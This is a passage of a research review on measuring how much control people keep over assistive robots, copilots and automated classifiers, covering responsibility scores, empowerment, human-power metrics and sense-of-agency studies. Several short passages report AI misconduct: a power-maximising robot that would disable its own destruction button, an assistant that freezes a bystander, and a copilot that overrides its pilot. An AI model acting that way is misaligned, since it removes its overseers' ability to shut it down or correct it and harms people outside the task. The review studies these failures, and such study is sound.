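Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the score predicts. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors. On each trial, they saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it stood for an intact or a defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed an automatic classifier's verdict. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and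 lost two for accepting a defective one.

The lengths overlapped heavily for half of the students and were easier to tell apart for the other half. Every student did 100 trials with a classifier that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time. On their own, the students with the easier task were about as accurate as the better classifier, and the others were about as accurate as the worse one.

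The predicted score is calculated for a person who knows how good the classifier is and combines its output with their own observation in the best way. The measured score comes from what the students did. The students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student | Classifier | Predicted score | Measured score | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
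| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction fails badly in the second row. These students should have relied almost entirely on the light, but they overestimated how well they could judge by eye and often overruled it, so they did worse than the classifier would have done alone. Their higher score therefore reflects real but harmful influence. Someone who used the score as a target for "meaningful" human involvement would have counted these students as a success.

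In the second experiment, 30 students with the harder task used two classifiers that were equally good at telling the items apart but had different thresholds. One threshold was based on the students' own payoffs for errors. The other was set to let almost no defective item through, so the classifier showed red in 80% of trials, and only about half of those items were defective. Douer and Meyer had predicted that people would rely much less on a classifier set to priorities different from their own, even if it could tell the items apart better than they could. The predicted scores were 12% for the matching classifier and 73% for the other, and the measured scores were 43% and 85%. The gap between 12% and 43% is close to the one in the first experiment, so it was probably not due to chance.

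Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the predicted and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98. This makes the model look more accurate than it is, because a correlation shows only whether the averages rise and fall together. It can be this high even when a prediction is off by more than thirty points.

The students' ratings of their own contribution also correlated strongly with the measured scores (0.94). But further analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on how much the students had contributed. The students answered questions about how much they had used and relied on the classifier, so their ratings probably reflected a judgement about reliance more than a feeling of being in control.

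### The spoiled milk

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the score at a dairy in Israel. When a sensor signals that one of the dairy's 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and signals "empty" for a container that still holds milk.

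Operators have some idea of which containers are full, because they connect the pipes for each refill, and they estimated that they would be right about 90% of the time. But the alert is right 99.975% of the time, so even when an operator suspects a false alarm, the container is empty in about 998 cases out of 1,000. Flushing a full container costs around 5,040 shekels, and walking over to check an empty one costs 750. Operators therefore do best by always obeying the alert, and those who do have a causal responsibility score of 0.

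The researchers then described a case to five people at the dairy. During a busy shift, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor, who had filled the milk container half an hour earlier, was out of the room. Of the five people, the control-room operator thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the finance chief, blamed the operator in the case, mostly because a call to the supervisor might have saved the milk.

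Douer et al. compare this to a known bias, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. That may be part of it, though five people are too few to establish a bias. The operator's colleagues also seem to have answered a different question. The score describes a policy over thousands of alerts, in which the operator adds nothing to the sensor. The colleagues were thinking about one morning, when the operator could have changed the outcome by acting differently. They may still have been unfair, since an operator who called the supervisor about every alert would be a nuisance. But it is fair to ask whether the operator made a difference that morning, and the score can't be used to determine that.

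### Replacing one party's input

A replacement test checks whether one party determined what happened. The observer changes that party's input, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the outcome changes. This would distinguish the expert clerk from the one who always obeys the machine. If someone secretly reverses the machine's recommendation in a few cases, the obedient clerk's decisions in those cases will reverse too, while the expert's will stay the same.

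To test the person's influence over a robot, the observer keeps the machine as it is and changes the person's side. There are two main ways to do this:

- Give the person a different goal. In the two-cup task, the experimenter draws "left" or "right" at random before each run and tells only the person. If the arm reaches the named cup in 95 runs out of 100, the information must have come through the person, because the machine never had it. A robot that always went left would succeed in about 50.
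- Replace the person's commands with noise, or with nothing. The success rate that remains is what the machine achieves by itself. Yoneda and colleagues did something close to this with the simulated pilot that gave no input.

Such tests require more than the other measures do. The observer must be able to rerun the situation, control the machine, and either set the person's goal or intercept their commands. For a real accident, the observer usually has to simulate the second run or guess how it would have gone.

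The answer also depends on what replaces the person's input. For the coffee drinker whose robot always picks the left cup, taking the hand off the stick changes nothing, but a firm push to the right would have changed the result. The first comparison tests the effect of what the person did, while the second tests what they could have done, which is closer to what empowerment measures. Replacing the input with noise is a further difficulty, because people correct errors as they see them and noise does not. A machine that has learned to work with people may also behave strangely when it receives commands no person would give, so a test with noise can understate what the machine contributes in normal use.

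A plain replacement test also fails when either party's action would have been enough on its own. Suppose a door opens if the person or the machine presses a button, and both press. Replacing either press with nothing leaves the door open, so neither party seems to have mattered. Douer and Meyer summarise a measure for such cases from research on responsibility in groups. It gives a party a score of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that party's action decisive. In the door example, each party's press would be decisive if the other party didn't press. That is one change, so each scores 1/2. Douer and Meyer consider the measure of limited use to designers because it applies to one known set of actions after the fact and doesn't account for chance, while designers need an average over future cases.

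### Brain signals with a copilot

When the person's signal is weak, it is especially important to ask who did what. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, describe a system from Jonathan Kao's laboratory at UCLA that lets people move a cursor or a robot arm using electrical brain activity recorded through a cap. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. Three participants had no motor impairment, and a fourth was paralysed from the waist down.

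The decoder distinguished four actions and turned each into cursor movement in one of four directions. For instance, the paralysed participant tried to move his left leg to send the cursor left. A person who wants to go left also tends to look left, and eye movements disturb the recording. So during training, the words "left leg" could appear at any of eight places on the screen, and the correct action moved the cursor there. This small replacement test changed where the person looked while keeping the intended movement fixed. Afterward, the researchers could recover the target's position from the decoder's internal activity only 8.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so the decoder had evidently not learned to rely on eye movements.

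In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets, each 2.3 cm wide, and stay on it for half a second. The copilot received the cursor's position and the decoded movements, but not the target. It estimated the probability of each target and pulled the cursor toward the likely ones. The preprint reports that participants without paralysis hit 2.3 times as many targets per minute with the copilot as without it, and the paralysed participant 4.3 times as many. A review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives these figures as 2.1 and 3.9.

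Most of the benefit came at the end of the movement. The median time from first touching a target to settling on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds. The time until the first touch also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. The copilot pulled on the cursor throughout, so we can't simply credit the person with bringing the cursor to the target and the copilot with holding it there.

In the arm task, participants had to pick up one of four blocks and put it on one of four crosses. They steered the arm themselves, and the copilot grasped or released a block when the arm came within 2.54 cm of a block or a cross.

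| Participant | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First without paralysis | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second without paralysis | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third without paralysis | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Switching the copilot off is a replacement test of the machine, and for the paralysed participant the copilot was clearly necessary. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the copilot's help, because switching it off also made the task harder. Participants then had to hover near a block for four seconds to trigger a grasp.

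In the arm experiment, the random instructions make it possible to measure how much the person contributed while the copilot was on, which cannot be measured by switching it off. There were 16 possible pairs of block and cross, the copilot did not know which pair the experimenters had named, and each attempt ended when the first block was placed. If the person's signals had carried no information, the arm would have matched the instruction in at most one attempt in 16 on average, however it moved. That would be at most 2 successes in 32 attempts, and the paralysed participant had 10. Both he and the copilot were necessary, and their parts were fairly distinct, since he chose the block and the cross and the copilot handled the grasp.

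The cursor task separates the person's contribution from the copilot's less well than the arm task does. Participants hit targets without the copilot, so their signals contained information about where they wanted to go. But a trial continued after the cursor settled on a wrong target, until it reached the right one or 24 seconds had passed. A copilot that received pure noise might therefore move the cursor from target to target and sometimes reach the right one by luck. Unlike the chance rate for the arm, this rate can't be calculated in advance and has to be measured by running the copilot with noise in place of the brain signals. The person's contribution is whatever they achieve beyond that rate.

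### One run, scored three ways

Suppose that in the two-cup example, the hand moves 2 cm during the half-second nudge to the left, and the machine then carries it the remaining 40 cm to the left cup in four and a half seconds.

| Measure | Result for the person | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time with human input | 10% | How long did the person steer? |
| Distance covered during human input | 5% | How far did the hand travel while the person steered? |
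| Angle between human and executed command | 0° for half a second, then undefined | Did the arm go where the person pushed? |
| Causal responsibility score, over many such runs | 0 | How much of the outcome does the machine's guess leave open? |
| Replacement of the nudge by one to the right | The hand goes to the right cup | Did the person's input decide which cup? |

The person scores 0 even though they chose the cup. The score can't be calculated from one run, so suppose the person does this a hundred times and wants each cup in half of them. The machine reads the nudge correctly every time and goes to the cup it has inferred. Its guess then predicts the outcome perfectly, which leaves no share of the outcome to attribute to the person, but the guess was right only because it followed the nudge. If Y is instead the machine's guess before the nudge, and that guess is always the left cup,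 it doesn't help predict which cup the hand will reach, and the person scores 1. Douer and Meyer's formula counts all of the machine's outputs, including the guess it makes after the nudge, so it gives 0. This makes it a poor fit for any assistant that works out what to do from what the person has just told it.

Under the replacement test, the person gets credit for the choice of cup but not for the path, because a different route planner in the machine would change the path far more than a slightly longer or firmer nudge from the person would. Replacing the machine with nothing leaves the hand 2 cm from where it started, without a cup.

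## Measuring what the person could still achieve

The coffee drinker who never pushes the stick could still get tea by pushing it firmly. Researchers have tried to measure this potential control as well as the influence a person actually exerts. Some count the outcomes a person's actions could produce, and others estimate how likely the person would be to reach each goal they might have.

### Counting the outcomes within reach

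In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of potential control that they named empowerment. They wanted to give artificial agents a reason to act even without a task, namely to seek states in which their actions can make a large difference. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe it as the capacity of a channel. Actions go in at one end, and the resulting states of the world come out at the other. Empowerment is the highest possible value of

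I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

where A is the action, S is the state that follows, and H is entropy, as in Douer and Meyer's score. I(A; S), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum covers every possible way of choosing actions, so what the person actually does has no effect on it.

Suppose a person can move an arm one square left, right, forward or back. If they choose each move equally often, the arm's next position has an entropy of 2 bits, and none of that uncertainty remains once we know the move, so the empowerment is 2 bits. When there is no noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. If walls block two of the directions, both of those moves leave the arm where it is, so there are only three outcomes and the empowerment drops to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With two moves in a row and no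 walls, there are 16 sequences but only nine squares where the arm can end up, so the empowerment is 3.17 bits.

Noise lowers empowerment. If a person uses a stick to choose between two cups but the arm goes to the wrong one 10% of the time, their empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The coffee drinker's firm push always works, so they have 1 bit of empowerment over the choice of cup even if they never push.

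### Helping without guessing the goal

A machine can try to raise a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place. The robot only needs to open the fourth door and one of those two, because opening the others would not let the person reach anywhere new.

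Their method, Assistance via Empowerment, trains an assistant by trial and error and adds a bonus to its reward for the person's empowerment. They first tested it on a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, and the assistant could move the blocks. In one set of 100 trials, the person started in the centre with a block on each side:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
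|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it and gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that raises empowerment would move that block because the block limits where the person can go. But with this assistant, the person needed nearly twice as many steps as with one that had a short, correct list of goals. Du and colleagues conclude that general empowerment is not the best method when the assistant can infer the goal accurately.

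They then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues had used. Calculating empowerment was too slow for training with real people, so they used a rough substitute, which simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. Each participant played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with this bonus and 50 with one trained without it. Participants landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001).

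The copilot with the bonus kept the craft slow and stable, but the pilot lost some control over the side thrusters. Participants rated their control over the lander's movement at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. The substitute rewards positions from which the lander can still go many ways, regardless of who steers it. A copilot that hovers keeps those options open but prevents the pilot from landing, which is the option the pilot wants.

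*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) measures how much information a person's actual behaviour sends into future states, rather than the maximum it could send. The paper calls this effective empowerment, and a coffee drinker who never pushes the stick has none. It proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well the person does on average. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals cover all states evenly and that every state can eventually be reached. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to a coding assistant.

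### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome, whether or not anyone might want it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a list of goals that the person might have. For each goal g they calculate C(g), the probability that the person would reach g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The person's individual power is

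log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all the goals on the list, and ζ is a number above 1, for which they suggest 2. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has a power of log₂ k bits.

The exponent ζ gives more credit for reliable control. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Suppose one button randomly brings cup 1 or cup 2, and another randomly brings cup 3 or cup 4. The person's choice of button conveys 1 bit about the outcome, so their empowerment is the same as with two buttons that each bring a particular cup. But they can get any particular cup only half of the time. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two reliable buttons.

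The measure also accounts for human error. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. With ζ = 2, the formula gives 0.72 bits for two options, rises to 1.47 bits for nine, and falls to 0.52 bits for fifty, because with that many options the person usually picks something they did not want. Empowerment would keep rising, to 5.6 bits for fifty options.

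A robot that maximised the person's power would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the discounted chance of the right result by 1%. One request for confirmation raises that chance from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second would lower it slightly. But a person can score highly for power and still be unable to get rid of the robot. Heitzig and Potham find that such a robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because the person could achieve less without its help.

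### How the measures are connected

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves how individual power and empowerment are related. The link is goal revelation, which is how much an observer of the whole run could learn about which goal the person was pursuing.

If people usually reach the cup they want, an observer can usually tell which cup they wanted by seeing where the arm ends up. A high chance of success therefore guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation. The machine has no direct access to the goal, so the goal can affect the run only through the person's actions. Goal revelation therefore can't exceed the information that those actions send into the run, which is known as directed information because it counts only the effect of actions on later states. Directed information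 in turn can't exceed empowerment, because the person's actual behaviour is one of the ways of acting that the maximum covers. In symbols,

B ≤ I(G; run) ≤ I(A → run) ≤ E

where G is the person's goal, A stands for their actions, E is empowerment, and B is the guaranteed minimum of goal revelation. If there are N equally likely goals and no run satisfies two of them, then

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1)

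where e is 1 minus the average of C(g)^ζ over the goals, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If the person does no better than chance, B is 0.

Individual power determines B but is not part of the chain. Suppose a person uses a stick to move an arm to one of two cups, and the arm reaches the intended cup 75% of the time and the other cup 25% of the time. With ζ = 1, which the proof allows, the person's power is log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits, but their empowerment and B are both only 0.19 bits.

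### A stick for lamps and a rewired stick

The chain holds in only one direction. High empowerment does not guarantee goal revelation, and high goal revelation does not guarantee that the person gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the first point with a board of switches and the second with a swapped interface, but a joystick example also works for both.

Suppose there are four cups, and the person can use the stick at any of three moments. A working stick can send the arm to any cup at any of these moments. Including the case where the person never uses it, that makes 13 possible runs and an empowerment of log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. A second stick doesn't move the arm, but at each moment the person can switch one of seven lamps on its casing or do nothing. This makes 8³ = 512 possible runs, or 9 bits. A third stick works like the first, but someone has rewired it so that each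 push sends the arm to a different cup from the one the person wants.

| Stick | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of getting the wanted cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Lamps only | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Rewired | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 0% |

An assistant that chose the stick with the highest empowerment would give the person the one that controls the lamps. Although the lamps never bring anyone a cup, adding more lamps or more time would increase their advantage in empowerment.

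An assistant that maximised goal revelation would avoid the lamps but could not tell the working stick from the rewired one, because with either stick an observer who knows the wiring can work out from the arm's destination which cup the person wanted. The rewired stick also passes a replacement test that checks only whether a different goal changes the outcome, but it fails one that checks whether the arm reached the named cup.

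A real person would soon notice the rewiring and push the other way, which would restore their chance of success. The table assumes they keep pushing as before. For a driver or pilot with seconds to react, that assumption may be close to the truth.

### Simulations and logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how often the measures disagree in situations not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 starting states each. In each state the person had eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. The chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 and B was 0.274.

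Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and B did so in 41.8%. Two random picks out of 50 would agree 2% of the time, so the measures have a lot in common. These environments made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was rewired.

B depends on what would happen if the person pursued goals they may not have, which no log can show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another minimum for goal revelation from two figures that an observer can estimate from logs:

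P · log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) · log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

P is the share of runs that satisfied the goal the person was pursuing, and Q is the share of the listed goals that an average run satisfies. Suppose the arm always brings exactly one of four cups and brings the right one in 90% of runs. Then P is 0.9 and Q is 0.25, so the runs reveal at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. If only a quarter of the runs brought the right cup, that minimum would be 0 bits.

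The formula can give a good stick and a bad stick the same score. With two cups, a stick that always brings the right cup scores 1 bit, and so does a stick that always brings the wrong cup. An observer therefore also has to check that P is higher than Q. The log must record what the person wanted in each run, independently of the outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the score to monitor a system but not to train it, because rewarding a system for its score corrupts the measurement.

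### When help for one person limits another

Even a good measure of one person's options leaves out everybody else's. An assistant that reserves the best meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment. They measure it as how much less empowerment the bystander has alongside the trained assistant than alongside one that acts at random.

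The test took place on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked toward their own goals, and an assistant learned to help only the user. One version raised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
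|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant that affected the bystander at random would cause a loss in roughly half of the layouts, so the rates near 50% are weak evidence that helping the user tends to harm the bystander. The differences between the two objectives are more informative. They could be due to chance in the first two rows but are very clear in the last two, which shows that the harm depends on what the designer trains the assistant to do.

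In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

The bystander could also lose out in less direct ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes stayed on the bystander's goal. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there.

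In 106 layouts that Yang and colleagues studied, an assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. As a remedy, they trained an assistant to raise the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues chose to weight the two people equally, and no measurement can determine whose options should count for more.

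The same question arises for individual power when a machine serves several people. Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. If this weighting is strong enough, no gain in one person's power can make up for another person losing their last bit of power.

### What the numbers depend on

All versions of individual power require a list of possible goals, and the score depends on how finely the list divides them. A person who can reliably get either of two cups has 1 bit of power. If the list distinguishes eight ways of gripping each cup and the person can choose among them, the same person has 4 bits. Losing access to a spoon that is not on the list does not change the score, even if the person wants the spoon. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot choosing its own list could pick one that makes its score look good.

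Measuring empowerment doesn't require a list of goals, but someone still has to decide which differences between outcomes count. Salge and colleagues count only where their simulated agent ends up, and ignore everything else it can sense. If we similarly counted only which cup the arm reaches, the lamp stick would have an empowerment of 0. That would solve the lamp problem, but only because we decided in advance that the person cares about cups.

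Individual power also requires a model of how the person would pursue goals they may never have had. If the model assumes a steady hand and the person has a tremor, the score will be too high. Empowerment assumes even more, because the maximum includes ways of acting that the person may be unable to carry out or may never think of. Observing the person more closely would help with goals they often pursue, but less with rare ones, such as stopping the machine in an emergency, where the person's potential control may matter most.

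Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the person's goal stays the same throughout a run. Heitzig and Potham allow goals to change, but each C(g) is still the chance that a person who pursues g succeeds. If an assistant persuades the person to want coffee instead of tea, and both cups remain as easy to reach as before, the person's power stays the same.

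## What people feel, and how they adapt to the machine

An observer can calculate a person's influence or empowerment without asking how the person feels. Measuring felt control requires the person's own report, and that feeling can rise or fall while their influence stays the same. Assistance also changes how people use the stick or the wheel, which complicates every measure based on their commands.

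### Asking people

The usual method is a questionnaire. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm to a small can under five fixed arbitration weights (α) from 0 to 1. Participants then rated four statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". The robot had the can's location. The weight applied only to the arm's direction, and the joystick set the speed, so even at α = 1 the arm stopped when the person let go of the joystick.

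As α rose, people reported feeling less in control on all four statements, and the arm took shorter paths. Collier and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 between felt control and path length, and suggest a possible trade-off between feeling in control and performing well. But the correlation combines runs with different values of α, and raising α both shortens the path and lowers the ratings, so it doesn't show that people who steered well at a given α felt less in control.

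Participants then set α themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. The average α stayed at or near 0.5 in about 54% of trials, was around 1 in 20% and was 0 in only 5%. The starting position probably influenced these choices, but few people chose the setting at which they had felt most in control.

In the comparator model, a common explanation of felt control, people predict what their action will do and compare the prediction with what happens, and a noticeable mismatch weakens the feeling of control. Collier and colleagues therefore suggest estimating felt control continuously from the angle between the person's command and the executed command. The angle was larger in runs with low ratings. But people may predict a result rather than a direction, which would explain why some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants felt in control while the robot had all the weight.

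Questionnaires record a considered judgement, which people can base on something other than control, such as how good the classifier seemed in Douer and Meyer's experiments.

### The judged interval between act and effect

Psychologists have looked for measures that don't rely on people's opinions about their own control. The best known is intentional binding, people's tendency to judge an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

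*Decoding time from space* (2026) describes the classic procedure for measuring binding. Participants watch a rotating pointer and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a sound. In some trials, the key press or the sound occurs alone. In others, the key press produces the sound about 250 milliseconds later, and people usually report the key press as later and the sound as earlier than when each occurs alone. Binding is the sum of these two shifts, so if the key press shifts by 15 milliseconds and the sound by 45, the binding is 60 milliseconds.

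In a simpler version, people estimate the interval directly. Someone who judges a 600-millisecond delay to be 520 milliseconds has compressed it by 80 milliseconds.

The measure seemed to detect intention. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024) reports that when Haggard and colleagues made people move by magnetically stimulating their brains, the perceived interval grew instead of shrinking. But binding also disappeared when people believed that the action had not caused the effect, so a belief about causes might explain binding without any feeling of control. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) cites later experiments that found similar binding without intended actions. It argues that the magnetic stimulation result also fits a causal explanation, because a person whose finger moves by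 itself has no reason to link that movement to the sound.

Some evidence suggests that intention does affect binding. In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (2024), participants judged the time of their action differently when they moved voluntarily than when an electric current moved them. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) cites a 2019 meta-analysis that found some effect of intention, along with effects of other factors such as predictability, but it also lists failed replications.

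Binding may not track what people report, even if intention contributes to it. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) found no significant correlation between binding and questionnaire scores in either patients or healthy participants. Seghezzi and colleagues had people learn by trial and error how long to wait before pressing a key. Binding weakened as their timing settled, although earlier studies had usually linked better performance with higher ratings of control. The decline appeared only when the feedback was forgiving and the sound after the key press was irrelevant to the task. The researchers suggest that people monitor the link between action and effect less closely once an action becomes routine.

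A designer who relied on binding alone could conclude that practice had made a driver feel less in control when it had only made the driver pay less attention to the timing. The experiments on assistance below all use ratings, which have their own biases, but participants are at least asked about control.

### Felt control without more influence

The timing of help can change how people feel about it. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, had 20 people without limb differences use a shoulder harness to close a simulated gripper around a slipping object. The gripper also closed by a fixed extra amount, starting between 0 and 600 milliseconds after the slip. This extra amount was enough to stop the object even if the person did nothing.

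Immediate help shortened the slip by 25 cm on average, and help after 500 milliseconds shortened it by 2.5 cm. Without help, people took a median of 380 milliseconds to react. They felt more in control as the help came closer to their reaction time, although never as much as with no help. When the help came later than their reaction, their sense of control seemed to fall again, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

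Part of this pattern reflects people's actual influence. Immediate help was complete after 200 milliseconds, before most people had begun to react, so they were right to feel that they had contributed little. Help after 600 milliseconds left them to do nearly all the work and gave no measurable benefit, yet they thought it had improved their performance. They also don't seem to have felt more in control than they did when help came after 400 or 500 milliseconds.

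Designers can also change how much control people feel without changing the division of control. *Auditory Feedback for Enhanced Sense of Agency in Shared Control* (Morita, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) added sound to a tracking task with a virtual gripper, which reduced the loss of felt control at a medium level of automation. In *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations* (2026), people who fully controlled a cursor felt less in control when it moved at a quarter of its normal speed. The share of control people actually had affected this feeling much more than the cursor's speed did, so in simple tasks, how much control people feel is a reasonable guide to how much they have.

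In a survey of 21 people about household robots, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) found that a third party's involvement in programming or operating the robot reduced felt control more than the robot's autonomy did. People felt more in control when they could program the robot themselves. Someone who programs a robot influences what it does even if they give no commands while it works, and a log of the run would not record that influence.

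### Drivers rate their own control

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep some control over, and responsibility for, systems that act on their own. The system must respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and responsibility for its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested whether drivers experience such control and whether this shows in their steering.

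Twenty-four people drove a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h and had to overtake slower traffic on a two-way road. The driver could steer but not brake. At some point in every automated run, the automation steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and the car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened.

Each driver did four runs with haptic shared control and four with traded control. In traded control, the automation handed steering to the driver when the driver's torque passed 0.2 Nm, and began to take it back once the torque had stayed below that level for a second. After each run, drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

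Drivers reacted faster to the failure, kept a longer time to collision and used a lower maximum torque with the shared wheel than with traded control. The difference in reaction time is hard to interpret because George and colleagues defined the driver's response as the start of a torque conflict with the shared wheel, but as the transfer of authority with traded control.

George and colleagues had also predicted 15 links between steering behaviour and ratings, but confirmed only one: drivers who had more conflict with the motor felt less understood by the car. The car followed a recorded path and never adapted to the drivers, so it could not actually understand them.

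George and colleagues also expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of sufficient control (a slope of 0.24, p = 0.014). They consider complacency, in which drivers who feel in control pay less attention, but doubt it because drivers both reacted faster and gave higher ratings with the shared wheel. However, their analysis already adjusted for the mode, so complacency could still explain the link within each mode. They also suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which feels more like control. Maximum torque was unrelated to the rating, which counts somewhat against this, although they measured torque over the whole run and not just during the failure.

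The link may also be a coincidence. Even if none of the 15 predicted links existed, testing them all at the 5% level would produce 0.75 significant results on average. George and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation, not general findings about drivers. In an exploratory comparison of the two modes, with no correction for the number of tests, drivers rated the shared wheel higher for sufficient control, safety and trust, but felt about equally responsible with both. George and colleagues warn that drivers may report feeling in control when their ability or authority to affect the outcome is limited. If the link is real, a designer who adjusted a car to raise the rating for control could end up with drivers who react later.

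### A robot that predicts whether people will switch

Most assistance methods treat the person's goal as fixed. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) instead let the robot estimate how willing the person is to change that goal. They call this willingness adaptability and write it as α, but this report uses ρ because α already stands for the arbitration weight.

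Suppose a person wants a robot arm to pick up the left of two bottles, while the robot rates the right one as the better choice. The person's pushes on the stick only inform the robot, which makes all the movements. The method works as follows:

1. The robot keeps a joint probability for the person's current goal and for ρ, which can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.
2. For each movement it could make, it predicts which bottle the person will think it is heading for. The model assumes that people judge this from the robot's most recent movements. In the experiment, it used only the last one.
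3. If that bottle differs from the person's goal, the robot assumes that the person will switch to it with probability ρ and otherwise stay with their own.
4. The robot chooses movements that maximise its expected reward. It gets 11 for the right bottle and 10 for the left, and loses 0.32 for each step in which its apparent goal differs from the person's.
5. The person's next push updates the probabilities. Another push to the left makes low values of ρ more likely, and a push to the right makes high values more likely.

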